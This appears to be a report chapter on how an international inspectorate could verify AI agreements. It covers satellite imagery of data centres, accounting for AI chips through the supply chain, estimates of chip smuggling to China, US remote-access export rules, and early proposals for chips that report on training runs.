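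Cost is the bigger obstacle to an inspectorate owning its own satellites. Poland agreed in 2025 to pay about €200 million for three Iceye radar satellites and ground equipment. That sum would buy commercial images for a unit like the IAEA's for many decades. The members who paid for the satellites would also sit on the inspectorate's board, where they could try to limit what the satellites photographed. Common Space, a non-profit group that wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid organisations, has found that it must first choose a country outside American control to operate from.

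### The monitoring agency that France proposed

Governments considered an international satellite service long before companies sold sharp images. In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The agency would have helped verify arms control agreements and monitor crises.

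A group of experts studied the idea for the UN and reported in 1981. They planned for the agency to start with a centre to interpret images from states' satellites, then add ground stations to receive the data directly, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts thought this was technically feasible and would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual spending on arms. That spending was then more than $500 billion, so even a fifth of 1 per cent would have been about $1 billion, roughly ten times the IAEA's whole budget.

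Opposition from the United States and the Soviet Union was probably a bigger obstacle than money. They owned nearly all the useful satellites, and neither supported an agency that would have weakened their advantage. The Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a similar body in 1988, but the United States remained opposed. The imagery unit that the IAEA opened in 2001 resembled the first stage, but it served the IAEA's own needs and got its images from companies instead of the superpowers.

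Western Europe did much the same in 1993, when the Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a satellite centre at Torrejón, near Madrid. The European Union took it over in 2002. The EU Satellite Centre has its own analysts but no satellites, so it buys commercial images and receives others from member states' military satellites. It has also worked for outside bodies, including the European monitors who watched the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine.

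An inspectorate could learn from the centre and perhaps borrow its analysts, but should not rely on it for images in a dispute. The EU's foreign policy chief directs the centre's operations, under the supervision of the Political and Security Committee. In 2026 the chief proposed accepting the American request to delay the Sentinel images, and the committee supported the proposal.

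## What can satellite images show about AI data centres?

An AI inspectorate that can get satellite images will be able to see much of what a large data centre needs to run. AI chips sit indoors, but they use so much electricity and give off so much heat that the site needs rows of heavy equipment outside. The sites are also huge. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 football pitches, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI.

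### Cooling, power and construction

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, explains what to look for. The resolutions in this table are approximate.

| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and new buildings | Bare soil, then large roofs | 10 metres |
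| Main hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | 50 centimetres |
| Substation | Grey yard with transformers and steel frames | 50 centimetres |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | 50 centimetres |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 centimetres |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 centimetres |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | 30 centimetres or better |

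Analysts need to see several of these signs together. A huge flat building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Substations in China and the Gulf are often inside buildings, and a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer.

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes a large area of ground. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and then install the cooling and power equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the rows of computers will fit inside. Analysts can also use images to check a builder's claims. On 21 April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that much of the ground had no foundations yet, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna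 may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". An inspectorate could check a state's declared building dates in the same way.

It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia, China, where analysts checked images of the cooling fans for coloured smears. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear. Parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers were further signs of operation. By August 2026 three buildings were running.

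Thermal images are a more direct test, and they have become much sharper since 2021. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that heat from chillers and substations will show when a site goes live. The article is marketing, but the principle is sound. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt (MW) building that had a reported start date of October 2025. All its rooftop cooling was in place but cold. An analyst with only an ordinary image might have counted those 50 MW as running.

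Radar probably adds less, because small fans and generators are hard to make out in radar images. But it can show construction through cloud, which would help in rainy places such as southern Malaysia, where companies are building large data centres.

### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI runs the main public survey of AI data centres. Its analysts usually start with a company announcement, a news report or an older database, as the survey's *Methodology* explains. If they know only the rough location, they search satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Once they have found a site, they buy sharper images, read permits and company documents, and estimate the site's power, chips and cost.

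Epoch AI's survey has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch put the share at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The survey now lists 99 sites. Their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts (known as IT power), or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads.

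Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same top speed. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

A small research group did this impressive work without spy satellites. But most of the sites are in the United States, where owners file permits and often publicise their plans. The 46 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many deliberately hidden sites the same methods would find.

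Epoch's power estimates rely heavily on cooling equipment. Its model uses the equipment's type and floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure. In practice, the model's results have been closer, at between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence. Epoch tuned the model on some of those values, so this comparison overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch's further analysis, which is more useful to an inspectorate, suggests that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

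The larger errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was obviously unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed, so an inspectorate would need a cooling engineer as well as imagery analysts.

### From seven cooling towers to a training run

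One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, so the model's estimate was within about 1% in this case.

Some of that heat comes from power supplies and lighting. Epoch assumes that a Google site's total power at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power, and that the heat to remove is somewhere between the two. Dividing the cooling capacity by 1.1, the midpoint of 1 and 1.2, gives an IT power of about 191 MW.

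Google uses its own chips there. Suppose an inspectorate found the same towers, but no permit, at a building that it believed held Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 draws up to 1,200 watts in Nvidia's large racks. Epoch's method multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. A B200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training, 2.5 times as many as an H100. The last row of the table assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent of that speed, with 30 per cent in the low case and 50 per cent in the high case.

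| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| B200 chips | 65,000 | 92,000 | 128,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 165,000 | 232,000 | 324,000 |
| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 0.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The low and high columns apply Epoch's factor of 1.4, so about one estimate in five would fall outside that range even if everything else were right. Spare cooling units and half-empty halls would make the true figures lower than the estimates.

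The type of chip affects the estimate even more than the power does. By Epoch's figures, Horinger's Huawei chips provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while B200s provide about 1,200. If the inspectorate could not tell which chips were inside, its estimate would range from 0.3 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a more than eightfold difference.

Whether this is good enough depends on the limit an agreement sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others set it at 10²⁷. This building could pass 10²⁴ within a working day, whichever chips it held, but passing 10²⁷ would take between five weeks and ten months. Images could therefore show that the building was able to break a strict limit. Under a looser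 one, the inspectorate would also need to know which chips were inside and how long they ran.

### What happens indoors

The owner can change the chips without changing the building much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the whole site's computing capacity will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. Most of the growth in capacity would come from newer chips, so an inspectorate that kept using its old ratio of compute to power would miss most of it.

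Images also rarely show who uses the chips. Cloud companies rent them to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch marks even Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. If an agreement limited what each developer could train, the inspectorate would have to get the users' names from contracts or from the companies.

Satellite images also cannot distinguish training a model from serving it to users, since both produce heat. They can sometimes distinguish AI from ordinary computing. At Horinger, for example, two zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need and a third does not. But cooling equipment only shows what kind of computing a building could support, not what is running there.

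Several buildings may work together on one training run or separately on unrelated jobs. The fibre between them is usually underground, and satellite images cannot show the traffic it carries. Epoch generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. That rule suits a survey, but enforcing a limit on single training runs would require evidence of which buildings worked together.

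Satellite images can support a fair estimate of a data centre's power use, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Once the type of chip is known, that estimate also gives a rough number of chips. The images seem to reveal little about the type itself. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use, but they were too pessimistic about power.

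### Small sites and borrowed buildings

A state could hide its chips by spreading them over many small sites, because smaller data centres need less conspicuous cooling, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 10 MW data centre, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s, fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. Such equipment stands out on a building that size, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre needs only air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

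Satellite images show equipment for power and cooling, and each megawatt supports more compute every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven, which implies about 40 per cent more compute per megawatt each year. With B200 chips, 10 MW of IT power already supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 hours but would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Fourteen such sites could reach 10²⁷ in 90 days if they could train together without losing efficiency.

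Existing industrial buildings may be a better hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider them easier to use than underground or underwater sites, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary deliveries and the staff go unnoticed. An aluminium smelter, for example, already has a large substation, constant power use and plenty of waste heat. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, though it didn't try to hide the cooling towers and turbines outside.

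Some large data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outdoors. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. An analyst who looked only for fans would miss these buildings, even though Amazon isn't hiding them. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

### Underground and underwater

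A state could present the digging for an underground data centre as mining, which also produces spoil and traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that methods for detecting underground sites may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW and note that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply that much in secret.

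An underground data centre would still have to release its heat. Removing 130 MW with river water would take about 3,100 litres a second if the water warmed by 10°C. That is five times as much as the Syrian reactor needed, and the pumps and pipes there were some of the IAEA's best evidence. A state could use air vents instead, but they would have to be large. Seeing such equipment would give the inspectorate a reason to ask for a visit, even though it might not prove that there was a data centre underneath.

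A data centre's heat is easier to hide under the sea. Teague and colleagues studied a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, housed in 75 to 100 steel pods about 35 metres down. In the worst case they considered, a current of only 0.17 metres a second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect the pods.

Running such a cluster would be much harder than hiding it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and fixing many common faults requires someone to unplug or clean a part. Laying the power cables also requires special ships. There are perhaps 20 to 30 of them in the world, and an inspectorate could track them by satellite. Teague and colleagues conclude that a finished cluster might stay hidden but that its construction or maintenance would probably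 expose it.

### Power, permit and building records

Records help most where images are weak. An American air-quality permit usually lists the backup generators and their capacity, and may include blueprints. But the project names in these records can mislead. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes 312 pages on a Stargate project in Texas that were filed under the name "Longhorn Data Center". For Stargate Abilene, Epoch compared six estimates of the power per building, some of them based on images. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

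Comparing records with images can also reveal a breach. In Memphis, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. An inspectorate would probably have to count turbines from satellite images, because a state can close its airspace.

Electricity records can show unusually steady demand. Bitcoin mines, paper mills and chemical works also draw power steadily, so a steady 10 MW load would justify further investigation but would not prove that a site is an AI data centre. Utilities would have to share the records, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests obtaining grid data through espionage, which would make the inspectorate dependent on intelligence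 services again. An agreement could instead require states to hand over records of all large grid connections and industrial power plants.

Even China publishes some useful records. In September 2026 a local government announced a completion filing for another building at Horinger, which helped Epoch estimate when the building would open. But nobody has to publish a filing for a secret site. Outside the United States, permits will mostly help the inspectorate check sites it already knows about.

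### How small a site can images find?

Researchers disagree by a factor of five or more about how large a data centre must be for satellites to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and doubts that people could find even these from images alone if they didn't know where to look.

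The lower figure comes from a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the exact limit is uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. They don't say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, analysts would have 10,000 false leads, while one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of real data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide.

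Searching a whole country is also expensive. Sharp images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $144 million. An inspectorate could cut this cost greatly by using free Sentinel-2 images to find new construction and buying sharp images only of those sites, but it would then miss chips that a state put in existing buildings.

Researchers also disagree about heat. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues called infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but Teague and colleagues have since shown how easily the sea hides heat. On land, a hot roof shows that a building is using a lot of energy, but many factories have hot roofs too. The new thermal satellites will probably be more useful for checking whether a known site is running than for finding an unknown one.

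Deliberate hiding makes every estimate worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, because a determined state could get around them. It also notes that building a data centre underground or disguising it would take more money and more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

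## Can an inspectorate count AI chips through the supply chain?

A state can hide AI chips in small or ordinary-looking buildings, but first it has to get them, and few factories can make them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect an inspectorate to do better by following chips from the factory than by searching for secret data centres.

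### From the wafer to the data centre

Most AI chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose customers include designers such as Nvidia and Google. TSMC prints the circuits that do the calculations onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, then cuts each wafer into rectangles called logic dies. Other companies, mostly South Korean, make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies. TSMC mounts dies and memory together in one package using a process called CoWoS. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging limits production, and Epoch AI estimates how much of each the leading designers use. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then build the packaged chips into servers, which may pass through several countries and owners before they reach a data centre.

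| Step | Public records | Records for sale | Records only a firm or government can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC's revenue from each type of process | Analysts' estimates of output | Wafers per customer, share of dies that work |
| Memory | Makers' financial reports | Market-share estimates | Shipments to each customer |
| Packaging | Statements about capacity | Analysts' estimates of output | Finished packages per customer |
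| Server assembly | Financial reports | Sales and price surveys | Serial numbers and buyers' names |
| Shipping | National trade totals | Single shipments, for some countries | Full customs declarations |
| Data centre | Permits, some public tenders | Satellite images | Inventories, leases, repair logs |

Without the last column, an outsider has to estimate chip counts from revenue. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, with estimates of prices and of which chips Nvidia sold. To illustrate, that revenue would mean 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which makes its figures the firmest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

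Components provide a second way to estimate the same number. Epoch AI works back from TSMC's wafer revenue and from reported packaging capacity, and allows for the months between making a part and shipping the chip. The estimate also depends on the share of dies that work, which TSMC knows but outsiders have to guess. A wafer has room for about 60 dies as large as the H100's, so it yields 48 chips if 80 per cent of them work and 45 if 75 per cent do. Guessing this share alone introduces an error of several per cent.

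Customs data are a poor basis for counting AI chips. Nvidia's servers and accelerator cards are declared under codes that also cover ordinary computers and their parts, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Import totals for all chips are also unreliable. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chips, yet the country reports only 3 per cent of world chip imports. Many of the missing chips probably arrive inside phones, cars and computers.

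Smugglers also lie on customs forms. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). In October they stopped another shipment, declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). In both cases the servers were bound for another Asian country.

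### The chip balance

With the makers' own records, an inspectorate could keep accounts much as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared = chips unaccounted for

Suppose the records show that factories made 10 million chips and owners destroyed 100,000, and states declare the remaining 9.9 million. These figures balance, but if the production figure is 2 per cent too low, about 200,000 chips are undeclared. If the records instead overstated production by 2 per cent, accurate declarations would fall about 200,000 short, and the inspectorate could accuse someone of hiding chips that never existed.

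If these were Nvidia B200s, they would equal about 500,000 H100s. That is a third of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's survey. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. A 2 per cent error is therefore too large even for an agreement with one of the looser proposed limits on training.

Accounts can be off by more than that even when nobody cheats. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category in its database of chip owners. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total.

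An inspectorate also cannot account for one country's chips separately from those of other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. On those figures, a 2 per cent error in the American count would equal about 14 per cent of China's total. To show that China has no undeclared foreign chips, the inspectorate would need very good records of the chips in the United States.

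An inspectorate would also need proof that chips had been destroyed. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that old ones hardly affect its total, but an owner under inspection might report working chips as scrap and sell them. The inspectorate could ask to watch the destruction of large batches, or to collect the remains and check their serial numbers.

### Serial numbers and random checks

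A register lists the chips instead of giving totals. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale updates the entry. Scher and Thiergart think such a register could be ready in less than a year.

With serial numbers, the inspectorate can match the factories' list against the owners' list. If 200,000 chips are unaccounted for, it can identify each one and question its last known buyer. Chips unaccounted for because of typing errors or lost paperwork should be scattered across many buyers, while stolen or smuggled chips are more likely to share a distributor.

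Owners could still declare chips they no longer have, so inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 2 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 150 are present is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The same sample size is enough whether the site has 5,000 chips or 500,000. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need to see about 3,000 chips for the same confidence.

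Inspectors should read each serial number electronically from a working chip, because anyone can stick a label on an empty box. If sites might lend each other chips, inspectors should visit them on the same day. Chips might also report their own location, which would reduce the number of visits. Random checks test only the chips that owners have declared. Inspectors can find undeclared chips by looking for serial numbers that a factory issued but no owner has claimed, so this method fails if the factory's list is incomplete.

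A gap between chips imported and chips found has already appeared at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did, since they might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

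Nvidia was also an awkward choice of auditor, because its chief executive had insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). An inspectorate would have had less reason to want the numbers to match.

### What outsiders know about smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to estimate how many reach China despite the controls. Their results are the best available evidence of how well outsiders can count chips that someone wants to hide.

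Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, one starting from the places chips leave and the other from the black market in China. For the first, its analysts added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each one sells. Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

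| Estimate | Method | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | Mainly sellers and their sales | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | CNAS figure for 2024, projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, first method | Alleged cases, scaled up | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, second method | Sellers and their sales | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
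| Epoch AI, combined | Both, with more weight on the first | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that they were very likely to agree. They also use some of the same cases, so they are not fully independent. The largest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that anyone detects, which Epoch AI puts at between 10 and 80 per cent. If 300,000 H100-equivalents were detected, the total smuggled would be 3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 375,000 at 80 per cent.

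The first method also depends heavily on the US government. Half of the alleged total comes from one US indictment, which accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China. Another 40 per cent is Megaspeed's missing chips. Without these two cases, only about a tenth of the total would remain.

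Other researchers have used evidence that did not come from prosecutors. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. The research group C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with company and Southeast Asian trade data, and traced restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes. Yang (2026) reported in November that some of the buyers were on American blacklists.

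Analysts can find signs of chip smuggling using only trade totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, suggests that smuggling explains the gap. IAEA analysts compare trade figures in the same way. The comparison worked here partly because selling these chips is legal in China, so buyers had little to hide from Chinese customs. If China had itself agreed to a limit, both buyers and sellers would have a reason to leave the servers out of their customs declarations.

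Outsiders have therefore established that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but they can estimate the amount only to within a factor of about five, and often a year or more late. The central estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3 per cent of the world's, hardly more than the accounting error in the example above.

### Chips sold before the register begins

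*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres. It notes that a country could avoid this check by using old chips or making new ones at home.

Chips sold before the inspectorate starts counting are a serious problem at first. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and nobody kept a central list of the chips. Nvidia and the server makers should have serial numbers and the names of their direct customers, but those records won't show who owns chips that changed hands afterwards. An inspectorate would have to combine the makers' sales records with declarations by owners, and might offer an amnesty to anyone who declares smuggled chips by a certain date.

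Unregistered chips made before the register began would matter less as the total stock grew. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock keeps growing at that rate, the chips that existed when the register began will make up 40 per cent of it after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. But an agreement that limited chip production would end this growth, so the unregistered chips would matter until they wore out, and the problem would last longest under the strictest agreements.

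### Chips made in China

Outsiders know least about the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies produce. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures on Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because information is so scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, so the largest part of China's stock is now the hardest to count.

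Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. If Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents, 4 per cent would still be 400,000, and outsiders who underestimated Huawei's output by half would miss 200,000.

The inspectorate would also need separate accounts for dies and high-bandwidth memory. A die without memory is not yet an AI chip, so it could be left off a register of finished chips and made into a chip later. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules, and that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before the controls took effect. The memory account may be more useful, because memory limits how many of the stored dies Huawei can use.

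To count newly made chips, inspectors would have to go to the factories. They could count the wafers that go in, the dies that fail and the packages that come out, and check whether the factory's purchases match those counts. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They think this could probably prevent secret production for years, because the machines come from a narrow supply chain.

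### Rented chips

A company can also use chips in another country. A register might correctly list 10,000 chips in Malaysia owned by a Singaporean company, while a Chinese developer trains a model on them from Beijing. None of the smuggling estimates above includes chips used this way. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

American export rules generally allowed such rentals until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data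 centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore around 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Either set of chips needs less than a megawatt of power, so a site that small is far below what satellites can find. Linked data centres count together, so a cloud company cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings.

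Companies that already provide this much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports certain information.

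The checks on customers are the most interesting part for an inspectorate because they oblige firms to collect information that no customs record or satellite image contains. But the rule serves American security interests, and companies are accountable to Washington. An inspectorate that relied on the results would get the United States' view of one rival, without matching information about American companies.

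### Which duties to report?

An inspectorate could get most of this information directly if the agreement required every member to pass the same laws. Five duties would cover most of it:

| Who reports | What they report | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and factories | Every AI chip's serial number and first buyer; dies and memory sold separately | Intelligence estimates of production |
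| Sellers and buyers | Each transfer, reported separately by both sides | Investigations of smuggling routes |
| Owners | Location, repairs and destruction | Tips about missing chips |
| Cloud companies | Large customers and their parent companies | Reports under American export rules |
| Customs authorities | Individual shipments, under a separate code for AI servers | Intercepted shipping documents |

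The first duty is the most valuable and probably the easiest to enforce, because it applies to few companies. Cloud reporting would meet more resistance, since customers' names are commercial secrets. A threshold like the American one would at least spare small customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government needs a scheme like this to know how China is using compute.

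CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that detailed data on smuggling are hard to collect under existing American law, and includes draft wording for a duty to notify the government about AI chips. An international version of this duty would send the notice to the inspectorate and the government at the same time, so that no government could edit it first.

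TSMC's records matter more than any other company's, but TSMC is in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which cannot join most UN treaties. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under arrangements that involve the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would give the United States a role in supplying the most important records, and China might not accept that.

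Reporting by both sides of a sale works best when the two sides have different interests. If a Taiwanese factory reports selling 50,000 chips and a Chinese buyer reports 40,000, the inspectorate can investigate the difference. But when Huawei sells to another Chinese company, or a factory in Arizona makes chips for an American developer, the government could tell both sides what to report. The inspectorate would therefore need its own people in the factories in both countries.

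## What could AI hardware report to an inspectorate?

An inspectorate can learn from a factory's records who first bought a chip, but not where the chip is a year later or what it is computing. Chips, or small devices attached to their cables and power supplies, could report some of this. As of December 2026, no inspectorate receives such reports, and most of the proposed methods exist only as designs or prototypes.

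### From Shavit's proposal to six layers

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out an early and influential scheme for checking how AI models are trained. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, a short code that changes if any number in the model changes. Developers would keep full records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which run each fingerprint came from. They would then repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether it produced the model the developer claimed. A secret run would leave fingerprints that matched none of the records. A large run uses thousands of chips, so inspectors would need to read only a small sample.

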